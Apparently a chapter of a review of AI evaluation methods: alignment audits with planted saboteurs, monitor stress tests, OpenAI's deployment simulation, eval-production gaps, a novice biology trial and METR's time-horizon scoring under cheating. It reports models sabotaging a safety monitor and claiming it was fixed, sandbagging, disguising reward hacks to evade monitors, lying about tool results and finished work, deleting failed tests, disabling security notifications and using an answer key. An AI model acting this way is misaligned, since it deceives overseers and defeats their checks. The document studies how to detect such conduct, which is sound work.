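### Rehearsing a pre-release audit

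Companies don't audit their models with AuditBench's small agent, so they also need to test the procedures they do use. Anthropic lists its own exercises in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Planted fault | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Human teams | Three of four teams found it |
| Ten quirks that instructions gave to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agent alone | Found seven |
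| Misalignment from realistic training in four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 | Agent, with a brief human review | Rated all four worse than their baselines |
| Sabotage by three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A person with an agent | Found all three and cleared two sound models |
| Bugs that a model inserts only after several sessions with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

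Anthropic says its audits succeeded in every exercise before the last. That is a generous description, because the agent missed three of the ten quirks. One of the three was passive sandbagging on research, which an auditor could mistake for lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra's unexplained loss of effort on safety work would be similarly easy to overlook.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes the exercise with the saboteurs in full. The researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private planning from the records and trained new models on the rest. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that the monitor was fixed.

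Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models. He estimated the probability that each model was trying to sabotage the company at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores and summaries for single transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence got lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The sound models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out by their average scores. The scores alone would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from released models.

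These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the exercise tests only the easy case. The samples were also small. Finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 29%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

### The fault that Anthropic's audit missed

In Anthropic's most recent exercise, the model could save notes to an external memory file, and it inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same file. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to find. The alignment audit missed it, even though Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal the behaviour or avoid mentioning it.

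An auditor who never runs a model through several sessions with the same memory file will not see the bugs, because the share of test inputs that trigger them, ε in Srivastava's formula, is zero.

Anthropic replies that its staff didn't use models in ways that would trigger the behaviour, so it would have caused no harm unless their usage changed. The audit itself was not sensitive to this fault, but Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected the bugs, and its training monitors flagged the data that had planted them. This is a reasonable defence of its overall precautions at the time. But Anthropic also considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, and one new tool could introduce them.

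Developers can test monitors in the same way, by planting bad transcripts instead of bad models. Anthropic's training monitors caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. When Mythos Preview had one chance to disguise hacks that the monitors reliably caught, the monitors still rated all of them as severe. When it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% were no longer rated as severe.

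Anthropic's monitor for internal use of Mythos Preview caught 87% of a set of difficult cases. This fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the bad action, and to 32% when another 200,000 came after it. Anthropic notes that the lowest figure is less relevant because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a long transcript. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found one strategy that the monitor almost never caught. A monitor's sensitivity therefore varies, and a developer who quotes a figure should say which faults it covers and how hard the model was trying to hide them.

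### What a clean result is worth

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued in July 2026 that a clean result is worth only as much as the method's sensitivity. Suppose that people give a model a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and that the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models. The calculation shown earlier for the restriction test then gives these results:

| Sensitivity | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
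|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 0% | 5.2% |

If the audit catches 90% of faulty models, a clean result removes most of the risk that a model is faulty, but if it catches only 30%, a clean result removes about a quarter of that risk. If it catches none, as with the memory-file fault, a clean result slightly raises the risk, because the audit flags some sound models and no faulty ones.

The 5% starting point is only a guess, but readers who prefer another figure can use the general rule. A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by

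(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

With these numbers, the odds fall to about a tenth of what they were at 90% sensitivity and to about three-quarters at 30%.

Planted faults are used to estimate an audit's sensitivity, but a small trial leaves the estimate very uncertain. If an audit detects 8 of 10 planted faults, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. The chance that a fault remains after a clean result could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. Detecting 80 of 100 would narrow the interval for sensitivity to about 71–87%, and the chance of a remaining fault to between 0.7% and 1.6%, but only if the 100 faults were truly different from one another.

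At 90% sensitivity, a flagged model in this example has only a 49% chance of being faulty, so the developer has to investigate before acting. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, testers would need to test about 60 sound models without a false alarm. None of the trials described above included nearly that many sound models.

### Planted and natural faults

A release decision depends on how well an audit detects natural faults, but planted ones may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse.

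Planting a fault can also leave traces that have little to do with the fault itself. When the agent made AuditBench models write the user's next message, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. One of the Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs completed the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An audit that relies on such traces will do better in the trial than on a natural fault.

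Planted faults can also be harder to find. A planting team can design a fault to defeat the auditors, as happened in the sandbagging game, whereas faults that arise in ordinary training are not designed to escape detection. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to have a fault doesn't need to reason about it, so there may be nothing incriminating for a monitor to read. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might have to do that reasoning in writing.

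A model with a hidden goal might struggle to keep it secret. In one of Anthropic's tests, an investigator agent tried to extract a password that a model had been told never to reveal, and no recent Claude model reliably kept it secret through long conversations. That test may exaggerate the difficulty, since the password was in the prompt and a hidden goal would not be.

Researchers can plant faults in several ways, as AuditBench does, so that the results depend less on any one method. Comparing the methods shows how much the detection rate varies, but not which version a natural fault would most resemble. Researchers can also let a fault develop through realistic training. Anthropic's four Sonnet 4 variants became misaligned in this way, and a brief review found highly concerning deception in all of them. But it also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the four baseline models,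 so the exercise shows more about detection than about false alarms.

The most direct check is whether audits caught natural faults that later came to light. In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In its assessment of these incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had found milder misalignment but nothing that warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

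The fault wasn't subtle, since it appears in 80% of runs, but as with the memory file, the audit missed it because it never included the situation that triggers it. The debate over whether planted faults are easier or harder to find is mostly about how well a model hides them, which explains neither miss. Teams that plant faults should vary the circumstances that trigger them at least as much as they vary the training, and should include long jobs, persistent memory and contradictory instructions.

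Trials with planted faults are better at showing that an audit is weak than that it is strong. If an audit misses a planted fault that the model isn't hiding, the model's developer has good reason not to rely on it for faults of that kind. Even if the audit finds the fault, the developer still has to ask whether a natural fault would appear under the same conditions.

The conditions include whether the model mistakes the audit for real work. Kissane and colleagues found that Petri's scenarios are often recognisable as tests. In one transcript from the exercise with the saboteurs, a model received an unauthorised request to release another AI system. It wrote that the request might be a trap, and that behaving well could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, as a sound model would, so the auditors could see its goal only because it had written it down.

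## Comparing test results with real use

An audit that finds planted faults may still be a poor guide to what a model does once people use it. Comparing test results with records of real use would check this directly. Few such comparisons exist, partly because developers rarely share the records and partly because most tests don't predict anything specific enough to check. If a model gives harmful answers to 4% of a set of difficult prompts about self-harm, nobody can calculate from that figure how many harmful answers its users will get next month.

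### A rehearsal with old conversations

Deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, produces a forecast in the same unit as the outcome. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
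2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The testers add these to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the testers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

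The messages come from ordinary use in their usual proportions, so testers don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble. But each simulated conversation stops after one reply. A real user would respond to the new model's reply, and the conversation might then diverge from the original. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

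The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, ranging from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they began looking at the outcomes the next day. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

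The simulation was compared with two alternatives. One was a forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's older test, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 behaviours.

### How good the forecasts were

Over the three releases after GPT-5, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine behaviours in the older test changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases, and the older test got it right in 7.

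This comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the older test's six errors concern extremist content, where it found no bad replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the older test in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. On 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older test 9 times, which is about what chance would produce. Developers can usually tolerate errors about small changes, so the result for large ones matters more.

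Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 the same as a rise from 100 to 200. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91. However, some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that gets this right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

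The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, but their data did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
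| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools (first row) tripled, and a developer relying on the previous model's rate would have had no warning. Of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a closer forecast than the previous model's rate for eight. This makes the method attractive, because forecasts are most useful for behaviours that change, although nobody knows in advance which ones will.

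The last row shows the worst failure, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated this 21-fold, whereas the assumption of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. A developer can't yet rely on a single forecast from this method when a 20-fold error would change the decision.

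The simulation's advantage over the older test is statistically fragile. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in the older test's estimates and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. Correcting them raised the p-value for beating the older test from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer count that result as confirmation. The older test was also a weak baseline for predicting rates, because it measures failures on hard prompts rather than in ordinary use. To convert its results into rates for ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to data from only three earlier models.

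### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the ones people will have with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers could separate these two causes once GPT-5.4 was in use.

Researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in how often a behaviour appeared had to come from the simulated conditions. To isolate the effect of using old conversations, they compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written in old GPT-5.2 conversations. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If simulated conditions make a behaviour look three times too rare and old conversations make it look twice too common, the forecast is two-thirds of the true rate.

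Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. With perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. Forecasts for later releases will test that explanation.

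The decomposition can't reveal errors in the grading, because the same grader, a GPT-5 model, judges both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can still match the measured rate, even though both are half the true rate. For several of the behaviours, the grader also has to find evidence of intent in the model's written reasoning, so these behaviours would become harder to measure if later models wrote down less of their reasoning.

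The rate of a behaviour in real use changes over time, so tests have no single rate to match. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions while a model was in use. The finding suggests that testers should use the most recent conversations rather than conversations from a model's whole release period, as this study did.

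### Whether the simulation looks like a test

Real user messages contain few of the signs that reveal a purpose-built test to a model. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and by searching the model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Purpose-built tests |
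|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The simulated conversations are clearly much closer to real ones than any of the tests are. But the copy of GPT-5.2 was never asked to pick the simulated version out of a pair, so the similar rates show only that a simulated conversation doesn't look like a test, not that it is indistinguishable from a real one. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. In a true forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies that are presented as the new model's, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own.

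Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, call online services and change a database hundreds of times in one job. Testers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the result of each action the tested model takes. For this experiment, the researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to online services. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them,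 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool results can still show a model that it is in a simulation, and that newer models are getting better at noticing them. The evidence for forecasting is also weaker for agents than for chat. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones, but this doesn't test a prediction about a new model.

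### Checks that outsiders can make

Only a developer has access to its own recent conversations with users. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They regenerated 100,000 replies for each of three models. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

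Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common. But WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models and might predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

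Researchers can also measure misbehaviour in real sessions rather than forecast it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the staff of Transluce, a research organisation. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

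This 2% is a share of sessions, so comparing it with the 0.26% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies that claimed unfinished work was complete does not show that coding agents are eight times worse. At 0.26% per reply, a session of ten independent replies would have a 2.6% chance of containing at least one such claim. Evaluators have to use the same unit for both before comparing test results with real use.

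### A test on which agents behave worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in comparable real situations. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite, that models will behave better in tests than in real use.

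According to the news site Infobae, the test was called "respect warnings" and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The gaps between test results and real use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of each gap may come from differences in the tasks. For example, if the warnings in the test were vaguer than real ones, every model would do worse on the test.

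The models suspected a test more often in the tests than in the real cases. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of real cases. Even the rates in real cases are far above those OpenAI found in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Perhaps an agent that comes across a warning tends to suspect a test even when the warning is real.

However, suspicion alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The purpose a model inferred for the test mattered more. A model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

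In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. A careful agent ignores these instructions. But a genuine warning not to run a script on live data can also appear as unexpected text in a file. An agent that mistakes the warning for an injected instruction will presumably ignore it and run the script, so the habit that protects it from attackers would make it fail a test of whether it heeds such warnings.

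These percentages could be misleading, because the attempts in which models guessed wrongly may have contained the oddest warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the right objective changed the rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

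The experiment shows that a stated objective can change the result, but it is weaker evidence about objectives that models infer for themselves. Telling an agent that the test is about respecting warnings also reminds it to respect them, and other attempts to alter a model's beliefs have similar side effects. Still, the models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps, as one would expect if wrong guesses were lowering the scores.

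The result means that a poor score on this test may exaggerate the danger, but it gives no reason to expect the same of other tests. If a model's wrong guess favoured good behaviour, the test would make the model look too safe. The gap between test results and real use depends on both the test and the model, so a correction calculated for one model could be badly wrong for another.

The test was still useful for comparing models, as OpenAI reports that those with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use. This finding is tentative because it covers only six models, and a rank correlation among six has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Gaps between test results and real use can also differ enough to reverse the models' order. For example, if one model scores 50% on the test with a gap of 10 points and another scores 45% with a gap of 37, the first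 would respect 60% of warnings in real use and the second 82%.

A large difference in scores between two versions of an agent is a useful hint, but it can't show whether either version meets a fixed threshold for release. Hsu and Arnesen's team has begun to track the gap between test results and real use directly, which should show whether it is stable enough to correct for.

### What records of real use leave out

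Real use is an imperfect reference standard. The ChatGPT study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, Codex users, people who reach the models through other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the rates may be least reliable for deliberate misuse.

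Monitoring also has gaps, because a monitor counts only what it recognises. OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next. Internal sessions by OpenAI staff reflect the habits of researchers, and other users will ask for different things. But real work produces failures that a test designer might never think of. One agent was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It interpreted this as covering security notifications too, and switched them off.

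Rare events are the most serious limit. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, an example from Williams and colleagues, a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including it. The researchers also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000, and their audit of real conversations found none. But that conclusion assumes that the auditor never overlooks a kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample. The evidence for this is that, in hindsight, the auditor would have discovered one fairly common kind, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1 came out.

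Testers can find more rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to match real use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns computer security, and testers make such conversations half of their sample. If the model fails in 1% of them, those failures occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall. This method works only if testers know which conversations are risky. It also can't show what a model will do with an ability or tool that earlier models lacked, because no past conversation involves it.

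OpenAI uses auditor agents that keep changing a task and its surroundings until the model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace data they had lost. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real use, because the agents create the situations that provoke it.

### Novices in a laboratory

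Conversation records are also a poor guide to how much a model helps someone do harm, because the harm happens outside the conversation. Developers often estimate this help by testing models on sets of questions. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, and a natural inference is that they could help a beginner make a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without language models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

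For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

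Four of the 77 people with models completed all three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the rate.

The models appear more helpful when partial progress is counted. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people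 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The participants' records suggest why high benchmark scores didn't lead to completed work. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants needed the exact sequence and the right chemicals for assembling DNA, the models often got them wrong. A benchmark would record such a mistake as a wrong answer, but a beginner can't easily spot it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

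The trial did not support predictions, based on benchmark scores, that these models would greatly increase the number of novices able to finish the work. But because all the models tested scored well (a restricted range), the trial can't show whether weaker models help less, so it doesn't show that benchmark scores are useless for judging risk.

The result is also old. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A laboratory trial this slow can correct general beliefs about how benchmarks relate to harm, but its results will rarely be ready in time to inform the release of the model it tested.

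### Agents at work in the world

Researchers can test an agent in real conditions more quickly by giving it a real job and watching. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use "open-world evaluation" for long, messy tasks of this kind. They list five typical features: live services or users, work that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, human help with irrelevant obstacles, and assessment by people who read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score. An evaluation can lack one of these and still count, as when Anthropic had agents build a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) in a closed environment.

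In the team's own first trial, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and waiting for Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

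The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A benchmark that scored only whether the app worked would have missed this. The finding is relevant to safety because the agent gave false information to a real organisation to complete a form.

A benchmark can underestimate an agent that fails because of a trivial obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. Open-world evaluators can remove the obstacle and see what happens next, so they are better able to discover what an agent can do at its best. But they have a much weaker basis for judging what it usually does. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Human help also makes it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent.

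Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models. If one agent publishes an app and another fails, the difference may come from luck, a slower review or a more helpful supervisor. Repeating the task a year later doesn't solve this, because the website will have changed and the agent may find an account of the first attempt online. They recommend that evaluators record every intervention, report costs and publish the logs. Other people can then check what happened in a trial, although conditions may still differ between trials.

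The most dangerous abilities are the hardest to study this way. Researchers could warn Apple about their app four weeks before announcing it, and the agent would have done little harm if it had misbehaved. But nobody can responsibly let an agent attack a hospital's network to see whether it gets in. Evaluators have to simulate such tasks, and they then need other evidence that the agent would do the same outside the simulation.

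## Case reports of misleading evaluations

In 2026, experienced testers published several results that they later corrected or said they could not trust. Their accounts show step by step how tests that looked sound went wrong.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon describes an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A curve of this kind has the form

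P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. Nor does it mean the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

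METR's time-horizon estimate depends heavily on tasks whose length is close to the horizon, and METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) revised its task suite, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that models could easily reward-hack. Even with the new suite, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

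### One model, three time horizons

METR warned in June 2025 that frontier models were reward hacking on its tasks. Reward hacking later roughly halved METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, from 13 hours to 6, and left it without a usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

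| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the run) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose that in six runs of a 20-hour task, an agent succeeds without cheating twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, the same three rules give 0%, an undefined rate and 100%.

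Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it couldn't have done the work. This can make a capable model look weak, which is the more dangerous mistake when an evaluation is meant to rule out a capability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem when it may only have read the solution. It also pushes the estimate far beyond 16 hours, the most METR trusts its suite to measure.

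Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on its honest runs. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would therefore look better than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because a test before release is supposed to reveal whether a model departs from the trend, and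 an evaluator can't find that out by assuming the trend has continued.

Other testers can follow METR in publishing the result under each defensible scoring rule. If a policy required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's scoring rules but not under its standard one. The evaluation would then not settle whether the model needed the safeguards, and readers who were given only the standard figure would not know that.

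A dispute over METR's scoring affects more than METR's own reports. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, 52 of which came from METR's time-horizon programme. The collection shows how heavily forecasters may depend on one set of tasks and one way of judging cheating, though it isn't exhaustive. The paper also compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's task suite. Where one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Changing the tasks can therefore account for part of an apparent acceleration.

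METR publishes a model's time horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. Models that cheat heavily may therefore be missing from its chart, and a trend line through the remaining models would not represent them.

### A model that found the answer key

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Its 1,266 questions tend to be extremely specific, with many conditions the answer must satisfy. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp as the likely source of the questions from their unusual form, then found the answer key and used it.

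After Anthropic published the model's scores, an improved detection system flagged solutions that the original system had missed. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records the corrections. In a multi-agent set-up, the new system flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered 8 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked the three flagged questions wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

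Both scores fell by three questions. In the multi-agent set-up, the model had a fair second attempt at its three questions and failed. The single agent never had a fair second attempt, so its corrected score may be too low. If Anthropic had marked all 11 questions wrong in the multi-agent set-up too, that score would have fallen to 85.94%.

The second attempts also bear on METR's problem, because in 8 of 11 cases counting the shortcut as a failure would have understated what Claude could do. Closing the shortcut and running the task again could also show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded honestly on long software tasks, which eleven web searches can't show. But rerunning a task that takes many hours takes more resources than repeating a web search, and the model may find another shortcut.

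Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the original score measured a mixture of web research and exploitation of the benchmark. The two are hard to separate because finding an answer key also takes web research. But people with real questions have no answer key for the model to find, so they can learn little from this kind of success about how well the model would work for them. In their view, the score still shows that the model can answer questions like the benchmark's under test conditions. Estimating how well it does research for ordinary users would require testing it on realistic requests.

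Retrieved answers had little effect on the BrowseComp score because they involved only 11 questions, less than 1% of the total. On a 40-question test of dangerous knowledge, 11 retrieved answers could raise the score by 27.5 percentage points and cause a false alarm. On a test of behaviour, retrieval could instead cause false reassurance, because a model that found the scoring guide would learn which behaviour passes.

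### Tests whose boundaries failed

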